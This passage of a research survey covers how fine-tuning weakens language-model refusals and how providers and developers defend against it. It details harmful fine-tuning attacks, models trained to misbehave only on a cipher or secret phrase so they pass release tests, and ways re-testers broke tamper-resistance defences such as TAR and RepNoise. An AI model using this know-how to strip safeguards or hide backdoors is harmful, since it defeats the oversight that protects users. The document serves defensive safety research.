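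The rise in similarity is consistent with a curving path. But the similarity was already 0.43 after one step, well above the 0 of a right angle, so much of the movement towards the old behaviour was present from the start. Blocking this one fixed direction cut the harmfulness rate from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss in task performance. A fixed restriction can therefore help a fair amount, even if something else accounts for the remaining 8.5%.

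*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* offers further support from experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on narrow data, then trained it on pretraining text again, which weakened the fine-tuned behaviour. They attributed part of this weakening to direct conflict between the gradients and the rest to curvature. Curvature mattered more as the fine-tuning data became more concentrated, so a behaviour can disappear even when the gradients don't conflict.

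This curvature describes how sharply the old behaviour deteriorates along the path. It differs from the curvature in Springer and colleagues' third condition, which requires the new task's loss to bend the path itself.

Guo and colleagues measured a sharp rise in sensitivity in the last layers after harmless fine-tuning, but sensitivity along a direction can rise without the direction itself changing. *RefusalGuard* found that harmful training steadily moved Llama's responses to harmful requests away from the original refusal directions as more attacks succeeded. Refusals may have come to depend on new directions, or the model may simply have stopped refusing.

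*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* gives reason to think that a safe starting direction may stay safe. Its method for restoring safety after fine-tuning makes harmful answers less likely, and it relies on losses on harmful text keeping much the same pattern as before. A stable pattern of losses doesn't prove that the sensitive directions in the weights stayed the same, but it would be surprising if they had changed completely.

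### Updating the protected directions during training

If the sensitive directions turn during training, a defender can measure them again and block the new ones. In the example where freezing s failed, suppose the defender blocks only the direction measured at the start. The safety loss is then 8 when training reaches x = 2. Measuring again at x = 1 reduces that loss to 2, and measuring again at x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 reduces it to 0.5. If the defender updated the direction continuously, the loss would stay at 0.

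By contrast, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, use F to define a fixed region of safe updates around the original model. In this example, their approximation would predict no damage from moving x to 2, because F assigned x zero sensitivity at the start. Such a region is reliable only for updates small enough that F hardly changes.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, update their protected directions between tasks. They designed the method for a model that learns several subjects in turn, with a low-rank adapter. It works as follows:

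1. Compute F for the adapter's weights from 500 examples, including refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.
2. Keep enough directions to account for 90% of the sensitivity, and reduce or remove each training step's component along them. The reduction is greatest in the layers that matter most for safety and can be slight in the others.
3. After each subject, measure the directions again and merge them with the old ones.
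4. Test the model on 200 harmful requests, and retrain it briefly on safety examples if its refusal rate has dropped by more than 5%.

The method also penalises changes to the model's outputs on the safety examples throughout training. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then programming, and averaged the results over five runs. Their safety score gives equal weight to refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias.

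| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| LoRA with 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SafeAnchor scored 82.6 for safety, compared with 39.2 for plain LoRA. This is a large gain with little loss of task performance, but updating the directions is only one part of the method. Guo, Wu and Yiu added monitoring because they expected indirect effects to get past the projection. The monitoring triggered retraining only three times in 15 rounds, so retraining probably explains little of the gain. The penalty on changed outputs could explain more.

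SafeAnchor doesn't update its directions while training on a subject, which takes roughly 940 steps. If B starts at zero, the first measurement also can't include any directions in A, so those directions stay unprotected until the first subject is finished.

Other methods update more often. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which deals with models that screen text for harm, keeps its safety directions fixed but recalculates their importance every 50 steps. This would detect a rise in sensitivity along those directions, but not a rotation of the directions themselves. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) recalculates the directions at regular intervals, but it addresses the reverse problem of protecting a model's general abilities while safety training changes its refusals.

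*SPARD* (2026) comes closest to following safety continuously. After a proposed training step, it measures the loss on a set of safety examples. If the loss is below a chosen limit, the step stands. Otherwise the method moves the weights by

−((safety loss − limit) / ‖g‖²) g,

where g is now the gradient of the safety loss, so the direction of the correction changes as the model does. In the turning example, suppose a step has taken the weights to x = 1 and s = 0, where the safety loss is 0.5, and the limit is 0.1. The correction moves them to about x = 0.99 and s = −0.04, which lowers the safety loss to 0.18. It falls short of the limit because the formula treats the loss as a straight line, and smaller steps would reduce the error. The correction can respond only to damage that shows up on the chosen safety examples.

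A defender can also limit how far the weights move, regardless of direction. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that safety loss can rise by at most the distance the weights move times the steepest rate at which that loss can change nearby. If that rate never exceeds 5, an update of length 0.1 can raise the loss by at most 0.5, whatever path the weights take and even if the sensitive directions change along the way.

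They tested this on Llama-2-7B, using general instruction data as a stand-in for safety training. A stronger penalty on distance preserved the earlier training better, as the theorem predicts. But the model learned less of the new task than when they instead mixed in examples resembling the earlier training.

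## What fine-tuning services can gain from restricting updates

A fine-tuning provider controls the training run, so it can fix an adapter's rank, choose which layers train, cap the learning rate, correct the weights afterwards, or refuse to release the finished model. In practice, providers leave some of these settings to their customers.

### What the services let customers change

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* lists three common settings for customers: the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. None of these controls the rank of the update or which layers it changes. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models and a few open ones, with the same three settings. Its service trains low-rank adapters, and *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists speed and price as the benefits for users.

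Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a setting that lets customers choose the size of the adapter, presumably its rank. In December 2025, Google Cloud listed sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that Amazon's Bedrock service still offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude in May 2026.

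Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, gives customers the most control. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that Thinking Machines runs the hardware and customers build their own training method from basic operations. In Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the usual starting point is a low-rank adapter, with a default rank of 32. Higher ranks learn more complex changes but take more memory and computing, according to University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*.

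OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with the original models on 14 January, so a model trained just before the deadline will run for about eight days. Microsoft, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it was extending training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

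In the email Sawers quotes, OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. It did not give safety as a reason. Microsoft also recommends adapters because of cost, so any protection their low rank gives refusals would be a side effect.

The learning rate is an odd setting to leave to customers, since gentler training prevented much of the damage in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. OpenAI advises raising the learning rate multiplier if training doesn't seem to converge, and making more passes over the training data if the model doesn't follow it closely enough. This advice is sensible for task performance, but a customer who follows it may weaken refusals without noticing. A provider could cap the multiplier, or at least test refusals again after each change.

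Restricting each fine-tuning job also doesn't cap the total change from repeated jobs. Microsoft lets customers fine-tune an OpenAI model that they have already fine-tuned. Two rank-8 updates to the same matrix can amount to a rank-16 change, and ten jobs that each move the weights by 0.1 can move them by 1 in total. To limit the total change, a provider would have to measure it from the original safety-trained model.

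### Three kinds of customer

How much a restriction helps depends on what the customer uploads. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, mostly news articles to classify, and varied the share that was harmful. They used rank-8 adapters throughout, a size Google offers. The table shows accuracy on the news task and the attack success rate on HarmBench. The last two methods in the table constrain the model's outputs instead of its weights.

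| Method | Accuracy, no harmful data | Attack success, no harmful data | Accuracy, 5% harmful | Attack success, 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.2% | 7.0% | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| Plain LoRA | 90.9% | 8.0% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 89.2% | 8.0% | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| AsFT | 91.3% | 9.0% | 90.1% | 65.0% |
| Constrained SFT | 90.2% | 7.5% | 90.0% | 42.0% |
| PACT | 88.6% | 6.0% | 89.6% | 9.0% |

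A plain adapter is enough for a publisher that wants its articles sorted by topic and uploads only harmless data. After training, the model gives about one more harmful answer per hundred harmful requests. Safe LoRA adds no protection in this case and lowers accuracy by 1.7 points. But a customer with thousands of varied instructions has more to gain from a restriction, because LoRA's early protection faded as such datasets grew. When narrow tasks did damage refusals, training only the least safety-critical weights prevented nearly all of the loss.

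The second customer is a shop that uploads its chat logs without noticing a few harmful exchanges. Neither low rank nor Safe LoRA protects it at the contamination level in the table. Freezing layers might, since it preserved most of Llama's refusals when 5% of the examples were harmful, though not at 15%. But that 5% was only five examples, compared with 250 in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A shop with a handful of bad exchanges is probably closer to the five-example case. On current evidence, freezing layers is worth trying for accidents of that size, but a provider that expects more contamination needs another defense.

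The third customer wants a model that helps with harmful requests, and can keep adding harmful examples until the restriction fails. The layer freezes that withstood a few such examples failed against 100. Capping the rank of the update is no better, because a single rank-one adapter was enough to make a 14-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned.

A restriction may still make this customer's task harder. Llama with frozen layers withstood fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples but not on 25, so the attacker has to upload more of them, which gives a filter more chances to catch them. The filter helps only if the examples look harmful. A restriction also does little for models whose weights are public, which Tinker and Microsoft both fine-tune, because the attacker can train the same model elsewhere.

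### Screening data and adding safety examples

Screening deals with bad examples before they reach the model. Microsoft checked the data customers used to fine-tune its GPT-4-era models for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a job fails if the harmful content exceeds a set severity, and the customer isn't charged.

Filters can also remove harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. Li and colleagues, whose filter found such examples in Alpaca, also used it on data for specific tasks. After training on filtered programming data, Llama 3.1 answered 10.25% of harmful requests, compared with 14.5% when examples were removed at random. Its programming score was also slightly higher with the filter. After training on mathematics data, it answered 14.5% of harmful requests with either method, so the benefit depends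 on the task.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for much larger datasets. It calculates how each example would change the weights and removes those whose effect most resembles that of unsafe answers. Removing 20% of a general-purpose dataset of 939,343 examples cut the success of an automated jailbreak by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' abilities. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight high-end processors. A customer with only 500 examples might be less willing to lose a fifth of them. A filter that judges each example separately also can't reliably catch a dataset whose examples are harmful only in combination.

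Mixing in safety examples takes less work than identifying safety-critical weights. The provider adds harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's data and trains as usual. In the mixed-data test by Hsu and colleagues, this cut Llama-3's attack success rate to 8.5%, slightly below Safe LoRA's result. The examples reinforce refusal throughout training, whichever weights the model comes to rely on.

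Too many refusals in the fine-tuning data can make the model decline reasonable requests. OpenAI warns customers about this, giving the example of a dataset in which 60% of the answers are refusals when only 5% should be in real use. Providers would add a much smaller share of refusals, but they should still check that the model answers harmless requests that contain alarming words.

### Constraining the outputs

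Output constraints let all the adapted weights change but penalise certain changes in the model's output. Constrained SFT, which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024, mainly restrains the first few tokens of each answer, where a refusal usually begins. With 5% harmful data, it cut the attack success rate from 93% to 42% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But when Wang and colleagues used it to train the same Qwen model on school mathematics with 10% harmful data, the model answered 80% of the harmful requests, and its mathematics accuracy fell slightly, to 56.0%.

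The researchers' own method, PACT, protects particular tokens wherever they occur. To find these tokens, the researchers had the safety-trained Qwen answer harmful requests and compared its probability for every possible next token with the pretrained version's. They kept the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most on average, including "I", "cannot" and "but".

Raising the scores of these tokens in the pretrained model cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens made little difference. Making a model say "I cannot" naturally produces refusals, perhaps of harmless requests too. Banning the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so they seem useful for inducing refusals but not strictly necessary.

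During fine-tuning, PACT minimises

task loss + λ × safety penalty,

where the penalty is a KL divergence that grows as the model's probabilities for the 50 tokens move away from the original model's, and λ sets its strength. A complication arises when a training example is harmful. Its answer starts by complying, and the original model becomes less inclined to refuse once it has read that start. PACT therefore blends in a second prediction, which the original model makes from the answer so far without seeing the request.

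This blend accounted for most of the drop in attack success rate. With 10% harmful data, a penalty on all tokens left the rate at 73%. Limiting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the rate only to 69%, and giving the most important ones extra weight lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the blend brought it down to 10.5%. The final version, which relaxes the blend later in each answer, did slightly worse on this test, at 13.5%.

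PACT has the best results in the table, but it is not a complete defence. Qwen still answered 29.5% of the harmful requests after being fine-tuned with PACT on school mathematics containing 10% harmful data. The harmful training examples were also all in plain language. If an attacker taught the model to give harmful answers in a code, those answers might contain hardly any of the protected tokens, so there is little reason to assume that PACT would prevent the attack.

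### Testing before release

The provider can also test the finished model and withhold it if it fails. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm and violence. OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft ran a similar test with limits that customers could not change.

Such a test can be unstable. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a dataset that had previously produced a passing model now produced a failing one, even with the same settings and random seed. OpenAI responded with an update.

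Determined attackers are a bigger problem because they can train a model to misbehave only when a prompt is written in code or contains a secret phrase. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried to catch them with an AI agent that inspects the training data, questions the model before and after fine-tuning, and adapts its tests to what it finds. In one case, the agent learned a cipher from three training examples, used it to ask a harmful question, and decoded the harmful reply.

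In tests, the agent audited eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes 20 times each. With all its tools, it detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. A standard set of harmful requests, used alone, detected 19.4%. Only 100 of the audits were of harmless models, so the 1% reflects a single false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to avoid it, detection fell to 6.2%. A smaller set of tools, without the data summary or the ability to run code, detected 45.3% with no false alarms and may be the safer choice.

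Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are attacks. At the rates above, the agent would catch five or six attacks and flag about 100 jobs from honest customers, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. Someone would have to review the flagged jobs before blocking them.

Restricting updates could make this review easier. Egler and colleagues attribute some of the agent's errors to harmless fine-tuning that had weakened the model's safety. If a restriction prevented that damage, fewer honest jobs would look suspicious, and the provider could use a stricter threshold. They did not test restricted updates together with this review.

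### Choosing a setting by safety and accuracy together

Suppose a provider has ten news-classification jobs, of which nine are harmless and one contains 5% harmful examples. It doesn't know which is which. It will release a model only if it answers at most 10% of the harmful requests, and it wants the best accuracy within that limit. The results from Wang and colleagues give these outcomes for three policies:

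| Policy | Average accuracy | Highest attack success rate | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA for every job | 90.9% | 93% | 10 |
| PACT for every job | 88.7% | 9% | 10 |
| Plain LoRA, then PACT if the model fails | 90.8% | 9% | 11 |

The third policy meets the safety limit with almost no loss of accuracy, and it requires one extra training run. But it depends on the test detecting the bad model. A model that misbehaved only after a secret phrase would pass, and the service would release it with no protection beyond the plain adapter.

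Choosing a method by accuracy alone can produce an unsafe model. When 10% of the news examples were harmful, Safe LoRA had the highest accuracy of all the methods, 91.1%, but an attack success rate of 95%. A service that looks only at safety can end up with a method that doesn't improve the model at the customer's task. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained on mathematics with 10% harmful data, Safe LoRA's attack success rate was 9%, within the 10% limit, but its accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 73.4% before fine-tuning. PACT reached 75.8% accuracy and answered none of the harmful requests.

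The provider would have to repeat the comparison for each model it sells. In the same mathematics test, a 1-billion-weight Llama fine-tuned with AsFT answered 7% of harmful requests, while the 8-billion-weight version answered 95%. The provider should also repeat each run with different random seeds and lengths of training, which *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* examines among the possible causes of changes in safety scores. The two-point gap in average accuracy between the first two policies might disappear in these repeated runs, but the gap between attack success rates of 93% and 9% would very probably remain.

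## What the evidence means for models with public weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can't restrict which ones fine-tuning changes, because whoever downloads them controls the training program and can leave the restriction out. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about filters on prompts and answers, which a developer can't impose on a model running on someone else's computer.

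The restrictions still have some use here, because many people who download a model don't want to remove its refusals. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its own records can freeze weights for the same reasons a fine-tuning service would. But protection against someone who wants to remove the refusals has to be in the weights before release. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they act, and only those applied before release carry over to public weights.

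### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt to build in such protection is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its main use is to keep a model from giving out knowledge relevant to weapons. It works as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary safeguard. Here, training pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, so that it answers as if it didn't know the subject.
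2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model on hazardous text for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
3. At several points along that run, measure how well the attack is going and compute the gradient that would make it go worse.
4. Compute a second gradient, on harmless text, that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.
5. Undo the simulated attack and update the original weights with both gradients. This is the outer loop, which runs 750 times.

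If θ stands for the weights, the outer loop minimises

λ × (tamper loss at attack(θ)) + (retain loss at θ),

where the tamper loss is low when the attack is failing, and λ sets how much that matters compared with ordinary abilities.

Computing the exact gradient of the tamper loss would require tracking how all 64 steps depend on the starting weights, which takes too much computation. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. Suppose a single weight starts at 2 and the simulated attack moves it to 1.4. The tamper loss has a gradient of −0.5 at 1.4, and the retain loss has a gradient of 0.8 at 2. With λ = 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (4 × −0.5 + 0.8) = 2.12. The next simulated attack starts from 2.12.

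The choice of tamper loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it very high for the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. Entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, worked better. Keeping entropy high after the attack eventually hindered the attacker at every simulated step.

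The table shows the average accuracy of a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Accuracy is measured on multiple-choice biology questions, a stand-in for weapons knowledge. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Version | Hazardous biology, before attack | Hazardous biology, after attack | Other subjects, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
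| Initial safeguard only | 27.3% | 61.6% | 59.7% |
| Simulated attacks only | 47.3% | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The initial safeguard hides the knowledge but does little to prevent its recovery. Nearly all the resistance comes from the simulated attacks. As a result, the model's score on other subjects fell by 12.6 points.

In the third row, the attackers were trying to raise the model's accuracy on hazardous biology, but it fell from 47.3% to 35.5%. This suggests that TAR works at least partly by making further training damage the model. Tamirisa and colleagues also note that when TAR keeps hazardous accuracy low after an attack, accuracy on harmless subjects is low too. Harmless fine-tuning still worked in their one test of it, where training on economics raised the economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%.

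TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five harmful fine-tuning runs, the TAR model answered 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama. Before any attack, the TAR model answered 31.4%, compared with 14.7% for ordinary Llama. So TAR made the model slightly more resistant to attack but less safe as released.

### Scrambling harmful representations

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, took a different approach, known as RepNoise, which involves no simulated attacks. They argued that ordinary safety training leaves a model's internal representations of harmful material intact, so an attacker only has to reconnect them. Their method tries to destroy the representations by minimising

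harmless loss + α × noise loss − β × harmful loss.

The first term preserves ordinary abilities. The noise loss falls as the activations for harmful text become more like random noise at every layer. The last term makes harmful answers less probable, and α and β set the balance between the terms.

After training on 10,000 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. With the RepNoise defense, it scored 0.12 or 0.13, and its general abilities barely changed. The defended model could still learn harmless tasks, such as turning data into sentences, as well as the original could.

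Rosati and colleagues also tested whether the defence had to reach the whole network. They froze different layers while building it, then attacked the resulting model with 1,000 harmful examples. Freezing roughly the last third of the layers made little difference, scoring 0.10 compared with 0.08 for the full defence. Freezing roughly the first third scored 0.73, worse than the 0.47 of a model with no defence. Against a larger attack, freezing even the last layer alone while building the defence weakened it badly. If a defence covers only part of the network, an attacker seems able to get around it by changing the rest, much as harmful training got around frozen layers.

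The method's inventors reported that more aggressive training could still defeat it, and so could harmful examples from a different collection than the one used to build the defence. A real attacker would probably use different examples.

### What happened when the training conditions varied

Later in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested both defences on the models released by the defences' inventors, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first repeated the original attacks with the training examples in a different random order.

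The original tests of RepNoise always used the examples in the same order. Over five shuffled runs, the most successful attacks made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates. Three of the attacks that TAR was supposed to resist each recovered more than 60% accuracy on hazardous biology in their best run. The best run matters more than the average because an attacker needs only one success.

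Switching to a widely used training program or slightly changing the training settings made the attacks more reliable. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that part of TAR's resistance came from extremely large gradients in the first few steps of an attack, which probably changed the weights enough to break the model. This fits the odd row in the table above. Attacks that avoided these large early gradients recovered the knowledge, so it must still have been in the model.

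Tamirisa and colleagues then found an error in their own tests. A software library had been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks used orderings that had already been used in TAR's training. After they fixed this, TAR's resistance held up across orderings for 500 steps but varied at 1,000. Their figures for TAR above come from the corrected tests.

The re-test also showed side effects. TAR's revised biology model scored 4.8% on school mathematics, down from 74.4%, and often produced gibberish when asked simple questions such as what microbiology is. The share of requests it answered in one harmful set rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, apparently because removing one kind of hazardous knowledge had weakened its refusals of other harmful requests.

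RepNoise's results still vary widely with the random seed. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the same attack on a RepNoise model gave harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 with three different seeds, while scores for a rival defence, BECON, stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise did worse on average, but would have looked better if only the first seed had been tested.

### A wider test of built-in defences

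Hossain and colleagues tried to make such comparisons more reliable. They attacked 21 models in nine ways and searched over 40 combinations of training settings for each pairing of model and attack, as a persistent attacker might. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly it complied. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general exam, so that a broken model would not be mistaken for a dangerous one. One attack on Qwen3-8B, for example, raised its harmfulness score but cut its exam accuracy from 59% to 18%.

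Every model failed to at least one attack, and the worst score was above 0.74 in all 21 cases. The models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra defences. The released TAR model did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but its exam accuracy was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. In a separate test of seven defences, RSN-Tune, which strengthens safety neurons before release, ended with a score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama and Qwen. This isn't surprising, because RSN-Tune was designed for harmless fine-tuning.

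Larger models were no harder to attack. In a smaller test, harmful training with adapters brought a 70-billion-weight Llama to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

Some defences did help against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this case, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, it lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a defence could be worth building into public weights for honest users whose data contains a few bad examples, even though a determined attacker would get past it.

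Whether an attacker trains every weight or only an adapter makes little difference on average. The mean score in these tests was 0.82 for harmful full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. Adapters preserved refusals much better than full fine-tuning on small harmless datasets, but that advantage disappears when the data trains the model to comply with harmful requests.

The choice can matter more for a particular defence. All of TAR's simulated attacks trained every weight, and only two of the 26 test attacks in biology used adapters. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's resistance to adapters varied, and Qi, Wei and colleagues confirmed that an adapter attack largely broke it. A defence trained against one kind of update may therefore fail against another, even a much smaller one. Adding an attack to the simulations can help. When Tamirisa and colleagues added one that had beaten an earlier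 version of TAR, accuracy after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. But developers can only add attacks they think of before releasing the weights, and attackers can invent new ones afterwards.

An attacker may not need to train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires, so surviving fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

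### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Another option is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the full data and others on data with weapons-related biology text filtered out.

A first filter searched every document for terms from a blocklist. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of those terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. In a milder version, a small language model also read the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

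They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, in two runs that trained every weight and two that used LoRA. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, an added safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues report only the average of the four attacks, so their result doesn't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning was more effective.

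This is much stronger evidence of durability than exists for TAR or RepNoise, but the attack was still small. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining and took 17 hours on two high-end processors. A forum essay, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts its cost at around $200 and adds that nobody has rigorously studied how resistance changes with model size. A well-funded attacker with the right text could train for much longer.

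A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on hazardous questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of their defences withstood such a passage combined with fine-tuning.

### Placing knowledge where it can be removed

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text, and some of it will be in documents that look harmless. *Gradient Routing* (2024) instead proposes controlling where a model stores what it learns. The method masks gradients during pretraining so that chosen data trains only chosen weights, which the developer can delete afterwards.

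Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of this in Anthropic's fellowship programme, called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of every layer for the knowledge they wanted to remove. In their main experiment that was biology, and the model had 254 million weights and learned from Wikipedia. Each article got one of three treatments:

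- **Labelled as biology:** the article passes through the whole model, but only the reserved weights change.
- **Labelled as something else:** the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled:** the article trains every weight in the ordinary way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently. The earlier method blocked gradients as they passed through the activations, which disturbed learning elsewhere and let some unwanted knowledge into other weights. Shilov and colleagues block only the updates to the weights.

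Any biology in the unlabelled articles can train the whole model, but once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they take up most of what the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model that learned English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leak got smaller as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

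To test how easily the models could regain their knowledge of biology, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mix of biology and other text. The table shows how much training each model needed to match one that had learned biology normally.

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, which scrambles the knowledge after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
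| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Deleting the reserved weights worked about as well as never showing the model any biology, chemistry or medicine. It worked slightly better than the milder filter, but perhaps only because the resulting model was slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared that model with a filtered model of similar general ability, the two relearned biology at about the same rate late in the run. The method also needed around 5% more compute to reach the same general performance.

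These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help anyone do something dangerous. Still, one training run produces both a model with the knowledge and one without it, so a developer could publish the model without it and offer the other only to trusted users through its own service.

### Why a made location works better than a found one

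Freezing the layers where researchers had found refusal failed, because their search showed only which layers refusal depended on at the time. Gradient masking instead determines during pretraining which weights will store knowledge of biology. It reserves some weights for that knowledge, prevents text labelled as biology from changing the others, and trains the others to work without the reserved weights. Deleting the reserved weights therefore removes most of what the model learned about biology.

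The remaining weights can still learn biology later, as the table shows, but an attacker has to teach it again almost from the beginning.

Removing a capability is very different from protecting a refusal. A model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the knowledge needed to explain it. An attacker only has to remove the refusal, and a hundred harmful examples have often been enough. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker has to find the material and train the model on it at length. The gap between a hundred examples and 92 million tokens is enormous, though the exact ratio means little because the two kinds of experiment use different models and measures.

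Using gradient masking to gather refusal into a few known weights would also be a mistake. Having a capability all in one place helps a developer delete it, and would help an attacker delete refusal in the same way. Removing a few safety-critical weights has already made Llama 2 comply with most harmful requests. For public weights, refusal that depends on the whole network is probably harder to remove, which was the goal of RepNoise.

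Deleting dangerous knowledge from a model can't fully replace training it to refuse, because many harmful requests require no special knowledge. A model that can write a polite email can also write a threatening one, and no developer could remove its ability to write threats without losing much of its ability to write polite emails.
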